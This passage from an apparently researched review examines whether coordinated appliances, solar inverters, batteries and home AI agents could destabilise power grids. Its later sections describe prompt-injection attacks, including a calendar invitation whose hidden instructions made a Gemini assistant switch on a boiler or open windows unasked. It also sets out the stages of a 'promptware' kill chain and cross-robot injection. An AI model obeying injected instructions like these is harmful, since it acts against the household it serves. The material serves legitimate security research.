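Soltan and colleagues were concerned that extra power might overload particular lines even when there was enough of it, and reserves do not fully address this. Huang and colleagues accepted that a rise in demand changes the flows differently from the loss of a power station. But they argued that if demand rises by 1% everywhere, the flow on most lines should also rise by no more than about 1%, so a cascade would start only if some lines were already on the verge of disconnecting. They inferred that the Polish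 model was not N-1 secure, meaning that it did not represent a grid whose operator was following the N-1 rule.

This reading is plausible, given the known errors in the Polish data, but it is still an inference because Huang and colleagues tested their own grid, not the Polish one.

Their own model had a similar problem, because some of its lines were overloaded before the simulated attack began. The researchers left those lines in service, assuming that the real relays would not have disconnected them. Under the rule in *BlackIoT*, the same lines would have failed without any attack. Much of the difference between 263 failed lines and none may therefore come from how each team treated lines that were already at their limits.

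Soltan's team had begun to relax its own rule by June 2019, two months before Huang's paper appeared. In *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* (MAD stands for "manipulation of demand"), Soltan, Mittal and Poor considered lines that can tolerate a brief overload while the operator adjusts the generators. They calculated how far an attacker could change demand at every location before some overload became impossible to prevent or clear. The limit was 9.6% for a 39-bus research model of New England's grid and 37% for a 30-bus test grid.

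Both figures are well above the 1% in the Polish case, and they differ widely from each other. The researchers suggested that the layout of the network and the locations of its generators and customers might explain the gap. They also used a simplified calculation that leaves out changes in voltage. Huang and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for disturbances of this size.

### Simulated attacks on a grid with 5,000 buses

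Huang and colleagues ran their main experiment on a model of a real regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. A confidentiality agreement kept them from naming the grid or publishing its layout, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. They simulated three sizes of sudden change in demand and expressed the increases as numbers of air conditioners, each drawing about 1,000 watts.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners required | Result |
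|---|---|---|
| 1% rise (822.7 MW) | About 822,000 | Frequency falls to 59.875 Hz and settles. No protection acts. |
| 10% rise (8,227 MW) | Over 8 million | Load shedding disconnects 5% of demand. Frequency stabilises and no further lines are overloaded. |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Different parts of the grid settle at different frequencies. Load shedding reaches 25% where frequency falls furthest. No generator disconnects. |
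| 30% fall | Not given | Relays disconnect 25% of generation. Frequency returns to nearly 60 Hz. |

The 1% case, the direct counterpart of the Polish one, was uneventful. Frequency settled after about nine seconds, far above the 59.3 hertz at which load shedding starts.

A 10% rise required ten times as many devices and did cause a power cut. Load shedding began about two and a half seconds after the rise and disconnected 5% of demand, or roughly 4,100 megawatts. The generators' response covered most of the rest of the rise. Flows on the lines returned to about their starting levels.

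The 30% rise caused frequencies to diverge between parts of the grid. Dabrowski and colleagues could not have seen this effect because they had modelled the whole European grid as one machine. After the first stage of load shedding, frequency began to recover in one part of the grid, probably because that part had more generators. Another part was still short of power, and its frequency fell through two more stages. By the end of the simulation, the frequencies had stopped moving apart but had not come back together. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a set of islands, each more vulnerable to the next failure than the intact grid.

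Load shedding cannot help when demand suddenly falls, because the grid then has too much supply. Instead, some generators were disconnected by their own protection systems. They did not all disconnect at once because their settings differed, and the remaining generators steadied the frequency. Many of the disconnected generators were wind farms, which contributed no inertia in this model, so losing them did little to reduce the grid's ability to withstand another disturbance.

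The researchers also simulated attacks that changed demand more than once, and again no generator disconnected immediately. They left open whether a longer campaign could gradually weaken the protections.

All of these results cover a short period. Huang and colleagues concluded that the protections were enough to prevent an immediate failure, but that operators might have to do more afterwards to restore stable operation. They also assumed that every protective device works as intended. Some real blackouts began when a badly configured device failed to act and turned one failure into two, on grids whose operators believed they were following the N-1 rule.

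Grids have also changed since 2019. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes low inertia as a lasting condition on grids where solar farms, wind farms and batteries replace conventional power stations, and warns that some load-altering attacks are especially dangerous there. Load shedding may also be less effective than in the simulations, because Bell's doubts about the British scheme apply wherever there is a lot of rooftop solar.

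### Assumptions about the attacker

Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full and unlimited control of the compromised share of demand, which makes the simulated attack stronger than a real one would be. An air conditioner that is already running can't be switched on again, and a charger with no car attached draws almost nothing. An attacker would therefore have to hijack more devices than the number found by dividing the compromised demand by 1,000 watts.

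They also assumed that all the devices change their consumption at the same moment, which again favours the attacker. Soltan and colleagues had noted that air conditioners need 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power. In the 10% case, load shedding had started long before that. A slower rise in demand would have given the generators more time to respond, and fewer customers might have lost power.

Their remaining assumption, that the compromised demand is spread evenly across the grid, could instead understate the damage. An uneven rise in demand could put much more strain on a few lines than an even rise, which adds a little to the flow on most of them. Huang and colleagues justified the assumption by imagining an attacker who takes over one brand of air conditioner, which people would own more or less everywhere. They acknowledged that this was speculation and proposed to study uneven attacks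 in later work.

The assumption fits accidents involving home AI agents better than attacks by someone who has studied the grid, so the reassuring results apply best to accidents. If a faulty update or a shared response to prices made many agents act together, the affected homes would be wherever the service had customers, and nobody would have chosen them for their effect on the grid.

### Attackers who know the grid's condition

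Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) replied in *MaDIoT 2.0* that an attacker who knows the grid's condition can do more than one who does not. In their simulations, such an attacker could sometimes cause a system blackout despite existing protections.

Cardenas also co-wrote the 2019 paper, and his two co-authors, Huang and Baldick, reviewed an early version of the reply. The two papers agree about evenly spread attacks by someone without special knowledge. When Shekari and colleagues repeated such attacks, the simulated grid recovered in the great majority of cases. They added that repeated failures could expose the attacker as owners and the electricity company noticed appliances behaving abnormally.

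Shekari and colleagues tested the stronger attack only on much smaller grids, using standard research models with 39 and 9 buses. They did not test it on the confidential 5,000-bus grid where the earlier defence had succeeded. But they published their models and code, so other researchers can check their result, which is impossible for results from the confidential grid.

The attacks became less effective as the attacker's information got worse. The study's main results assume accurate information, so a real attacker might achieve less.

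The protections can also be changed. When Shekari and colleagues changed how load shedding works in their model, the attacks succeeded much less often. The revised scheme also handled the ordinary failures they tested, although they wanted further analysis before anyone relied on it. *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) proposes making the relays that respond to abnormal voltage adapt to a suspected attack. The reply is therefore a stronger criticism of current settings than of automatic protection in general.

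Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Zocca (2023) argued in *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* that Huang and colleagues could have missed dangerous combinations because they had tried only a few attacks under a few grid conditions. Goodridge and colleagues generated attacks at random on small research grids and recorded which ones triggered an emergency response.

On a 39-bus model adjusted to satisfy the N-1 rule, 100 hours of ordinary random sampling found no harmful attacks, but a search method designed for rare events found thousands. The rule therefore made harmful attacks rare but did not eliminate them.

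Satisfying the N-1 rule also raised the amount of demand an attacker needed. On the N-1-secure model, single-step attacks triggered a response only when at least 64% of demand was open to manipulation. On a version that did not satisfy the rule, the figure could be as low as 12%. Attacks that changed demand several times required smaller changes than single-step attacks.

Goodridge and colleagues used a low threshold for harm, counting an attack as harmful if at least one protection disconnected a line, a generator or some customers. By that standard, the 10% rise in Huang's simulation was a successful attack, although Huang and colleagues present it as a successful defence. Both descriptions are fair, because customers lost power but the grid kept running.

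### Conflicting tests of the western grid

Three US national laboratories have used detailed models of the western North American grid to simulate sudden changes in demand. Two found little harm, while the third found that the grid could split.

In *Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Consequence Assessment*, Maloney, Pratt and colleagues (2023) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used a grid model with more than 20,000 buses (connection points), which companies use to plan and operate the real grid. They added the car charging demand forecast for 2028, about 8,600 megawatts, then disconnected all of it at once. Protective equipment then disconnected about 30 megawatts of small generators and 466 megawatts of other demand. Frequency stayed well below 60.6 hertz, the lowest level at which the standard lets large generators disconnect because frequency is too high. The researchers found no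 significant harm to the grid in this scenario or in a second one with varying demand.

Sandia National Laboratories reached a similar conclusion with a model of the same grid that included all the protection for its generators and transmission lines. When all car charging in the model stopped at the same time, the change in frequency stayed within the limits of the North American reliability standard.

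A real event gives some reason to trust such models' predictions of frequency. WECC (2025) reported that an actual loss of about 1,400 megawatts of demand raised the western grid's frequency by about 0.08 hertz, and that a simulated loss of nearly the same size raised it by 0.075 hertz. But Maloney and colleagues simulated a loss about six times as large as the real one, and the agreement may not hold at that size.

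The charging studies are also limited because both laboratories cut demand, whereas most of the blackout predictions involve a rise. Maloney and colleagues followed the grid for only ten seconds after the loss of charging and did not consider how much heat the lines could withstand. Their result therefore does little to show whether overloaded lines would fail one after another, as they did in the Polish simulation.

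Kenyon, Maguire and colleagues (2021) at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory reached a more worrying conclusion in *Bulk Electric Power System Risks From Coordinated Edge Devices*. They assumed that one cloud service managed the thermostats for 10%, 15% or 20% of the region's home air conditioning, and that an attack, a software fault or a human error made all those air conditioners switch at the same time. A home-agent service shared by many households would create a similar situation.

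In a spring case with low demand, frequency moved much further than it would after the loss of two large nuclear units, the failure the western grid's planners use as a benchmark. Many rooftop solar systems then disconnected. In a summer case with high demand, the main problem was low voltage. This also disconnected a lot of solar power, and the grid separated into parts.

The researchers left out load shedding so that they could compare the effects of the three shares of air conditioning. Load shedding saved the grid in the nine-bus example, so leaving it out makes the spring result in particular hard to take as a forecast. The summer result is harder to dismiss, because that kind of load shedding responds to low frequency and might not act in time, or at all, when the problem is low voltage.

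Kenyon and colleagues also included the disconnection of rooftop solar systems when frequency or voltage is abnormal, which is not among the four protections Huang and colleagues modelled. Maloney and colleagues considered protection only on the high-voltage grid, so their study does not test these disconnections either. None of these studies combines load shedding, transmission line limits and the loss of rooftop solar in one simulation of a real grid.

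## The view that solar inverters and batteries matter more than appliances

When Kenyon and colleagues simulated air conditioners switching together, rooftop solar systems disconnected as a side effect. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) consider the solar systems themselves the bigger danger. They argue in *Grid Trouble in Paradise* that an attacker can do as much harm with inverters as with appliances, using "orders of magnitude fewer devices". If they are right, estimates based on air conditioners and water heaters leave out the most important equipment.

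Their argument depends on the fact that an inverter, unlike a heater, can change the voltage of the surrounding grid without changing how much energy anyone uses.

### Reactive power and voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Unlike frequency, it differs from place to place on the same grid, so voltage problems usually start locally. Most equipment works properly only within about 10% of the nominal voltage.

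In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current reverse direction many times a second. When they rise and fall in step, all the power flows to the customer, whose devices turn it into heat, light or motion. Engineers call this active power, and the appliance studies measure it in megawatts. Motors and transformers also need energy to build up magnetic fields, and they return it a fraction of a second later when the fields collapse. Reactive power is the rate at which this energy flows back and forth.

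Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a grid needs sources near its customers. Large power stations used to provide most of it. Inverters can now provide it too, because they generate alternating current electronically and can shift its timing relative to the voltage. Network companies use this ability to steady the voltage in areas with a lot of solar power.

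An inverter has to fit both kinds of power within its rating, $S$:

$$P^2 + Q^2 \le S^2$$

Here $P$ is active power and $Q$ is reactive power. An inverter rated at 10 kilovolt-amperes and delivering 6 kilowatts of active power can also supply or absorb 8 kilovars of reactive power, since $6^2 + 8^2 = 10^2$.

A heater draws almost no reactive power. An air conditioner's motor draws some, but someone who can only switch the machine on and off can't choose how much. Unlike an appliance, a battery can also go from charging to discharging, so its active power can change by up to twice its rating.

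A home AI agent would probably get only part of this control. A household might ask it to store solar power for the evening or sell some at a good price, and both are decisions about active power. The installer or the network company normally chooses the reactive power settings, and a householder has no obvious reason to change them. An intruder in the manufacturer's cloud service might have wider access than the agent.

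### Solar equipment on the open internet

Raymaker and colleagues first measured how much solar equipment anyone can reach over the public internet. They found 66,379 hosts, or machines with their own internet address, in more than 150 countries. About 95% had a web page for managing the equipment. At least 11,826 appeared to run software with known vulnerabilities.

The researchers identified those vulnerabilities from the software versions that the hosts disclosed, and caution that a match does not confirm an attack would work. The manufacturer may have repaired the software without changing the version number, or the owner may have turned off the affected feature. The hosts include inverters, devices that only monitor a solar system, and portals that manage several devices or sites (about 3% of hosts), so the worldwide count can't be converted into megawatts.

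Other searches have produced different totals. *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks* (Casey, 2026) reports on a Dutch team's study of commercial installations.

Much of the exposure lasts, since 64% of the hosts that Raymaker and colleagues found in their first search turned up again about four months later. More than half of the hosts in the second search had no brand the researchers could recognise, and many seemed to belong to installers or other companies that combine equipment from several manufacturers. Better factory settings would not fix those hosts. Efforts by manufacturers can help, though. One told the researchers that it had been working to take its devices off the open internet, and its count fell from 451 to 394 between the searches.

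The count of 66,379 is a poor measure of how many inverters a fleet of home agents could control. It leaves out inverters that connect only to their manufacturer's cloud service, which is how an agent would usually reach them. It can also include hosts that have no connection to any AI system.

### A worst case for Oahu

To study what such equipment could do to a grid, the researchers used a synthetic model of the one on Oahu, a Hawaiian island with an unusually large share of solar power. The model's designers built it to resemble the island's grid without copying it. It has 37 buses, 89 transmission lines and a peak demand of 1,100 megawatts.

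The team had found 571 exposed devices on the island with serious weaknesses, and used satellite images to confirm solar panels at each location. Together these devices accounted for 41.1 megawatts of generation, or 3.7% of peak demand. The researchers then calculated, separately for each bus and line, the worst voltage or overload that a single attacker could cause there by controlling all 571. The other generators in the model adjusted their output automatically, up to their physical limits.

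| Worst case, calculated separately for each place | Places beyond the limit | Most extreme result |
|---|---|---|
| Low voltage | 18 of 37 buses | 27% below nominal |
| High voltage | 4 of 37 buses | 11% above nominal |
| Overloaded line | 6 of 89 lines | 12% above normal rating |

Low voltage was the most serious problem. The paper's introduction lists the 18 buses as more than 10% below nominal voltage, but its detailed results give the drop as more than 20%. Motors consume over half of all electricity, and many draw extra current when the voltage is low, which can overheat them. The line overloads were milder, and operators can often tolerate an overload of about 12% for a few minutes while they correct it.

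Raymaker and colleagues explain that the worst cases in these results can't all happen at once, because the inverter settings that do the most harm in one place are generally not the worst for another. Elsewhere they write that manipulating 41.1 megawatts "drives" 18 buses below the limit, which could suggest that one attack pushes all 18 out of range together. They don't report how many buses a single attack could push out of range.

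They also assumed that the attacker knows the grid and controls every device at once, so they describe the results as an upper bound. When they repeated the calculation with smaller shares of the devices, low-voltage violations first appeared at 40%. In the model, defenders could therefore prevent these violations without securing every inverter, although a few lines could still overload.

### Whether fewer devices would be enough

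Much of the gap between the 571 devices on Oahu and the millions in earlier studies comes from the difference in grid size. The regional grid that Huang and colleagues modelled had about 82,000 megawatts of demand, roughly 75 times Oahu's peak. Oahu also has no cable to a neighbouring grid that could support it.

The devices also differ in size. The 571 Oahu hosts average 72 kilowatts each, for a total of 41.1 megawatts, while the appliance studies assumed about 1 kilowatt for an air conditioner. A typical home solar system produces several kilowatts, so many of the Oahu hosts must be on commercial sites or connected to more than one inverter. An attacker would need many more home inverters to control the same amount of power.

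The studies also measured different kinds of harm. Dabrowski and colleagues asked whether frequency would fall far enough to start load shedding. Raymaker and colleagues calculated the steady voltages and flows the grid would settle into, but did not simulate frequency or the relays that disconnect customers when voltage is too low. A voltage 27% below nominal would probably not persist on a protected grid. Relays might disconnect some customers and keep power on for the rest, or solar systems and generators might disconnect themselves and make the problem worse. A steady-state calculation can't show whether Oahu would suffer a system blackout, as Spain and Portugal did in 2025.

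The researchers also attached each solar system in the model directly to the nearest bus on the transmission network, whereas a real home inverter connects through a local network with its own transformers, voltage controls and limits. Some of an attack's effect might never reach the transmission network, but neighbouring homes could have voltage problems that the model doesn't include.

A fair test of the claim would run an appliance attack and an inverter attack on the same grid and measure the same harm, which Raymaker and colleagues did not do. Their physical argument is sound, since an inverter gives an attacker a way to influence voltage that a heater does not. But they haven't established how many appliances it would take to do as much harm as one inverter, least of all on a large grid.

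### Solar power in a European model

Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct comparison in *MaDIoT 3.0*. They used a simplified model of the European grid with 66 buses and about 15,600 megawatts of demand. They replaced two conventional generating units with 546.5 megawatts of small-scale solar generation in the part of the model that represents southern Europe. This was enough to supply about 10% of demand where it was installed, the share they estimated for Spain in 2030.

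They expected the change to alter how the grid responded to appliance attacks, and it did, but it made the attacks less harmful. Attacks on demand triggered protective disconnections significantly less often than on the same grid without solar power. In the worst case with solar, demand ended up 1.2% lower than before the attack, while the same attack without solar cut demand by about 13%.

The researchers attribute most of the improvement to higher voltages. Generating power close to customers had raised voltages in the area by about 1% on average, so they had further to fall before relays acted. Losing two conventional units also reduced inertia, but frequency was never the main problem in these simulations, and the remaining generators kept it within limits.

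*MaDIoT 3.0* also reports simulations of attacks that switched appliances on and disconnected solar generation at the same time. For the same total power, these attacks succeeded less often than attacks that only switched appliances on. The paper therefore concludes that compromised demand mattered more than compromised solar in this model.

One set of results does favour that view. When the researchers repeated an appliance attack and also disconnected all the solar generation, the success rate rose from zero to 38.8%. The worst of these simulations ended in a voltage collapse in which relays disconnected about 15% of demand. Some increase was to be expected, though, because adding solar made the total attack larger.

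Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues let the attacker disconnect solar systems but not change their reactive power. Raymaker and colleagues consider that second ability decisive, so the two studies don't contradict each other on that point. However, Raymaker and colleagues also write that attacks on demand can't achieve the same manipulation of voltage, which conflicts with the European model, where such attacks did their damage mainly by lowering voltage, as in Kenyon and colleagues' summer case. An attacker who controls appliances has some control over voltage, though it is cruder than that of an attacker who commands inverters.

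The location of the compromised demand mattered too. Attacks became less successful when the researchers spread the same demand over more of the network, as an accidental failure of a home-agent service would tend to do. The model leaves out local distribution networks and any response by human operators, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if it triggered even one protective device.

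### The attack on Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Raymaker and colleagues cite the attacks as proof that the risk is "not hypothetical". CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, reported in its official *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attackers got into the substations connecting the farms to the grid and damaged control and communications equipment there.

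The companies that run the local networks lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at the time.

One of the larger figures in circulation comes from ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026), which put the affected capacity at about 1,200 megawatts. Capacity is what the sites could produce in good conditions, and solar farms produce much less on a winter day. Even losing all 1,200 megawatts at once would be well under the 3,000-megawatt sudden loss that the continental European grid holds reserves to cover.

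The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. In August 2026, investigators disclosed that a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 people, had been attacked the same day. This time the attack had a physical effect, shutting down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Staff restored them quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant's managers at first blamed the failure on a mistake by contractors working on the site.

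Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

The attack in Poland shows that a capable group was willing and able to sabotage many small energy sites at once. It is weaker evidence about homes, because the targets were commercial sites with their own high-voltage substations, and the attackers damaged the equipment that connects those sites to their network operators. They didn't coordinate inverters to push voltage or frequency out of range, so the attack doesn't show whether that would work.

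In Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026), Brian Vad Mathiesen, a professor of energy planning at Aalborg University in Denmark, says a coordinated attack on enough solar installations could cause local power cuts, depending partly on where the installations are. The article describes a nationwide blackout through private solar panels as unlikely. Denmark's new security rules apply to companies that handle more than 25 megawatts, so many small installations fall outside them. In Switzerland, the national cybersecurity test centre wants binding standards for inverters, home energy management systems and manufacturers' clouds. Swissolar, the solar industry's trade body, supports the idea in its *Stromnetz und Cybersicherheit*.

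### Forecasts about grid batteries

The most alarming predictions about batteries come from Centrii, a London energy cybersecurity firm with a commercial interest in the threat. It estimates that an attacker who compromised 400 large batteries, about 29% of the British fleet, could black out the whole country. It puts the chance of at least one major attack by 2031 at 92%, or 61% if governments required security certification and regular drills.

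Zorz (2026), in *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, pointed out that the 92% comes from 10,000 simulations that assumed certain rates of compromise and a 15% annual improvement in attackers' abilities. No such attack has ever happened, so those assumptions can't be checked against past cases. Centrii's document also includes a far smaller estimate for destabilising a regional grid, and Zorz noted that the company had not reconciled it with the national figures.

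Centrii can cite academic research showing that manipulating a battery fleet could push frequency outside its normal range, a much milder outcome than a national blackout. Business Quarter's *Battery cyber-risk model puts billions in focus* (2026) stressed that the research does not validate Centrii's probability, its 29% threshold or its estimate of £2 billion to £10 billion in damage. Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, told Zorz that a large enough coordinated swing would take frequency towards 48.8 hertz, where Britain's automatic load shedding begins. A national blackout would also require that protection to fail, and neither article reports evidence that it would.

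These batteries are still worth protecting. Britain relies on them to steady its grid frequency, so an attacker who controlled many of them could create a disturbance and weaken the response to it at the same time. But Centrii's estimate of 400 units is for commercial installations that average nearly 5 megawatts each. A home battery typically delivers a few kilowatts, about a thousandth as much, and we can't infer from the estimate how many home batteries an attack would require.

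## The view that AI agents create a common point of control

Most of the grid studies begin with the attacker already in control of the devices. In the older threat model, the attacker takes control by finding a flaw in a type of appliance and breaking into each unit, as Mirai's operators did with cameras and routers.

An AI agent could let an attacker control a heater without breaking into it. A household that wants its agent to run the heating has to give it permission to do so. Anyone who can influence the agent can then use that permission, however well the manufacturer has secured the heater.

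Many homes could act together in three ways. An attacker could hijack households' agents one at a time, for example by sending each a message with hidden instructions. An attacker could also break into a company whose service already commands many homes. Even without an attacker, many copies of one model could make the same bad choice because they share the same training. Researchers have hijacked a real assistant, and a security failure has exposed thousands of homes through one company. The evidence that copies of a model would act alike comes mostly from laboratory tasks unrelated to appliances.

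### Hijacking one home at a time

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested assistants that run on Google's Gemini model. These assistants can read a user's email and calendar, and the phone version can also operate connected devices in the home. The researchers sent the user a calendar invitation that contained instructions for the assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation along with the real appointments. Later in the same conversation, it turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights, none of which the user had requested.

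Google designed the assistant so that the component that reads the calendar could not start the component that controls the home. But a central model directs both and reads their output, so calendar text could still influence what the model did next.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts and filmed the results. They showed that the attack could work on a product in everyday use, but they did not report success rates. Three of their 14 scenarios involved the home devices. Most of the others were digital, such as stealing emails or streaming video of the user.

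Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method they adapted from a car industry security standard. The impact score reflects the worst of four kinds of harm to the user: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood score averages six factors, including the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. The researchers then estimated how the ratings would change if developers added a set of safeguards.

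| Action in the home | Impact on the user | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Moderate | High | Low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios rated high or worse without safeguards. Of the three home actions, opening the windows rated worst because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the occupants. A hijacked boiler would mostly cost its owner money, perhaps for days if nobody is home. These ratings consider only harm to the individual user. For the power grid, the boiler would rank above the windows because it affects the grid and they don't.

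The lower ratings are also estimates. The researchers judged that, with the safeguards in place, an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. These judgements lower the average likelihood score to about 1.17 out of 3, just under the 1.2 upper limit of the "unlikely" category. A slightly less optimistic judgement about any one factor would return the boiler's rating to medium and the windows' rating to high.

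The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond before they published. It then required users to approve sensitive operations, including device control, and added a filter to detect malicious instructions. Google said it had rerun the original attacks with many variations to check the defences. It called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks, but credited the researchers with helping to shut down a new kind of attack. Prompt injection remained a problem for Gemini after these changes. In June 2026, Caswell (2026), in *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp*, reported another such flaw, which a cybersecurity firm had found.

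Nassi and colleagues describe the extra effort of attacking more people as negligible, because the attacker only has to send more invitations. Sending them does take little effort, but many would have no effect. Some users' calendars reject invitations from strangers, some users never ask an assistant about their appointments, and others have no boiler connected to the assistant.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. In these demonstrations, the assistant acted when its owner talked to it. Different owners would do that at different times of day, so the boilers would come on at scattered times rather than all at once, as in the grid simulations.

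### Persistence, spread and remote command

To control a fleet of home agents, an attacker would need instructions that survive in each home, reach many homes and make the agents follow later orders. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, including Nassi, 2026) examines how far real attacks have gone in this direction. "Promptware" is the paper's word for prompts that work like malicious software, and "kill chain" is the security industry's term for the stages of an attack.

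Their chain has seven stages. The attacker gets instructions into the model's input, overcomes the model's refusals, learns what the model can access, makes the instructions persist, sets up remote command, spreads to other systems and does the intended harm. Many attacks skip some stages. The researchers sorted 36 research demonstrations and real incidents by the stages each one reached.

| Period | Cases | Persisted | Spread | Allowed remote command through prompts |
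|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 or 6 (the paper gives both) | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 1 |

The instructions can persist in two ways. They may sit in a mailbox or calendar and take effect each time the assistant retrieves them, or they may get into the assistant's long-term memory and influence every later conversation. The calendar invitation persisted in the first, weaker way, since it depended on the user asking about the calendar.

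Some of the attacks spread from person to person. In one demonstration, an email assistant copied the malicious instructions into its outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants would read them. Brodt and colleagues also count movement between programs on a single device as spread. They include the calendar invitation because it reached other applications on the same phone, although it did not travel from one home to another.

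Remote command matters most for a fleet because it lets an attacker change what the hijacked agents do after the original message has arrived. Only two of the 36 cases achieved it through prompts alone, and neither of those attacks spread. In a few others, the attacker used the AI system to install ordinary malware and then controlled the computer through that malware. No case completed more than five of the seven stages, and only the calendar invitation attack involved home appliances.

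By January 2026, attackers or researchers had achieved each part of a hijacked fleet somewhere, but nobody in this collection had combined them. The trend in the table still gives some support to people who worry about such a fleet, but it is rough. The collection contains cases its authors considered prominent, and the increase is partly due to more researchers looking.

An attack could also spread without prompt injection. Barrett (2026), in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, reported Anthropic research warning that small AI models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves across poorly secured devices. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, gave robot vacuums and smart fridges as examples. This would be closer to an old botnet than to a hijacked agent, because the software would break into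 each device instead of using permissions an agent already has. The warning concerns what such models may soon be able to do and does not describe an outbreak.

### One service behind many homes

An attacker who gets into a vendor's service does not have to fool any AI model. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how easily this can happen. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a video game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum, and the servers accepted it as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

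Azdoufal found that he could watch live video from strangers' homes, turn on microphones and put together floor plans. The flaw was in how the company's servers checked ownership, so he had this access without breaking into anyone else's vacuum. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

Home AI agents rely on the same kind of token, so a similar mistake by a maker of chargers or heaters could expose every device it manages. Attackers also often use stolen credentials. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named credential theft as a technique used against their cloud management systems.

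Kenyon and colleagues imagined a single cloud service that controlled the thermostats for 10% to 20% of a region's home air conditioning. The vacuum case makes such a common point of control more believable, because Azdoufal found that one fault in a service can expose all its customers. It does not show that any service controls so large a share of a region's electricity demand. Robot vacuums use little power, and the 7,000 devices were far fewer than the 210,000 air conditioners in the Polish simulation. They were also scattered across 24 countries, on several separate grids. Lichtenberg does not report that anyone sent a command to all of them together.

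An attack might also spread between homes through an agent provider's software. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated several household robots in a kitchen, with one AI model planning for all of them in a single request. When the researchers tampered with one robot's input, other robots sometimes carried out the malicious instructions too. Using a separate request for each robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

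That experiment used a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, with no safety filters and only five runs for each type of attack. The robots also shared a room and a task, so their designers had a reason to plan their actions together. A provider has much less reason to put two unrelated households into one request. It would more plausibly send every home the same standing instructions, and an intruder who changed those instructions could affect every home.

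### Copies of one model

Many agents running on one model could do the same thing even if the provider's servers were perfectly secure. Copies of a model do not behave identically, because AI models choose their words partly at random and each home agent receives different information about its household. The question is how much similarity remains.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured algorithmic monoculture with simple questions, such as "name any city". They compared people with 16 AI models under three conditions. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second was rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third was rewarded for giving a different one. Each model's partner was usually another copy of the same model.

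When the goal was to match, copies of a model did so 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When the goal was to differ, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. They often used the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure, but chose the same obscure thing.

Trying to differ is more like electricity use, because a grid benefits when households spread out their charging. The models did better when the researchers told them to list many options and then choose one at random. Pairs of different models also matched less often. These results favour Bell's suggestion of small random delays for individual devices. Ordinary software can generate a random delay reliably, whereas an agent trying to pick an unusual time may pick the same one as its copies.

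Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much similarity matters in a large group. Suppose the decisions of $N$ agents each vary by an amount $\sigma^2$ (the variance), and the average correlation between any two agents is $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that they vary independently, and 1 means that they move together exactly. Then:

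$$\text{variance of the group's average} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as the group grows, and this averaging makes the combined demand of independent households easy to forecast. The second term stays the same however many agents there are, so even a partial correlation stops a large group from averaging out.

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded directly to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. They found that averaging the decisions of even an unlimited number of such models would leave about half the variance of a single one. The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, though with only 21 pairs of models the test could have missed a modest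 one.

They then put AI traders into a simulated market. Adding more AI traders brought prices closer to the true value when the information was accurate. But when all the traders read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market without AI traders. Whether the agents' similar behaviour helped or harmed the market therefore depended on what they had been told. A wrong price signal or weather forecast might affect home agents similarly, but Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond finance.

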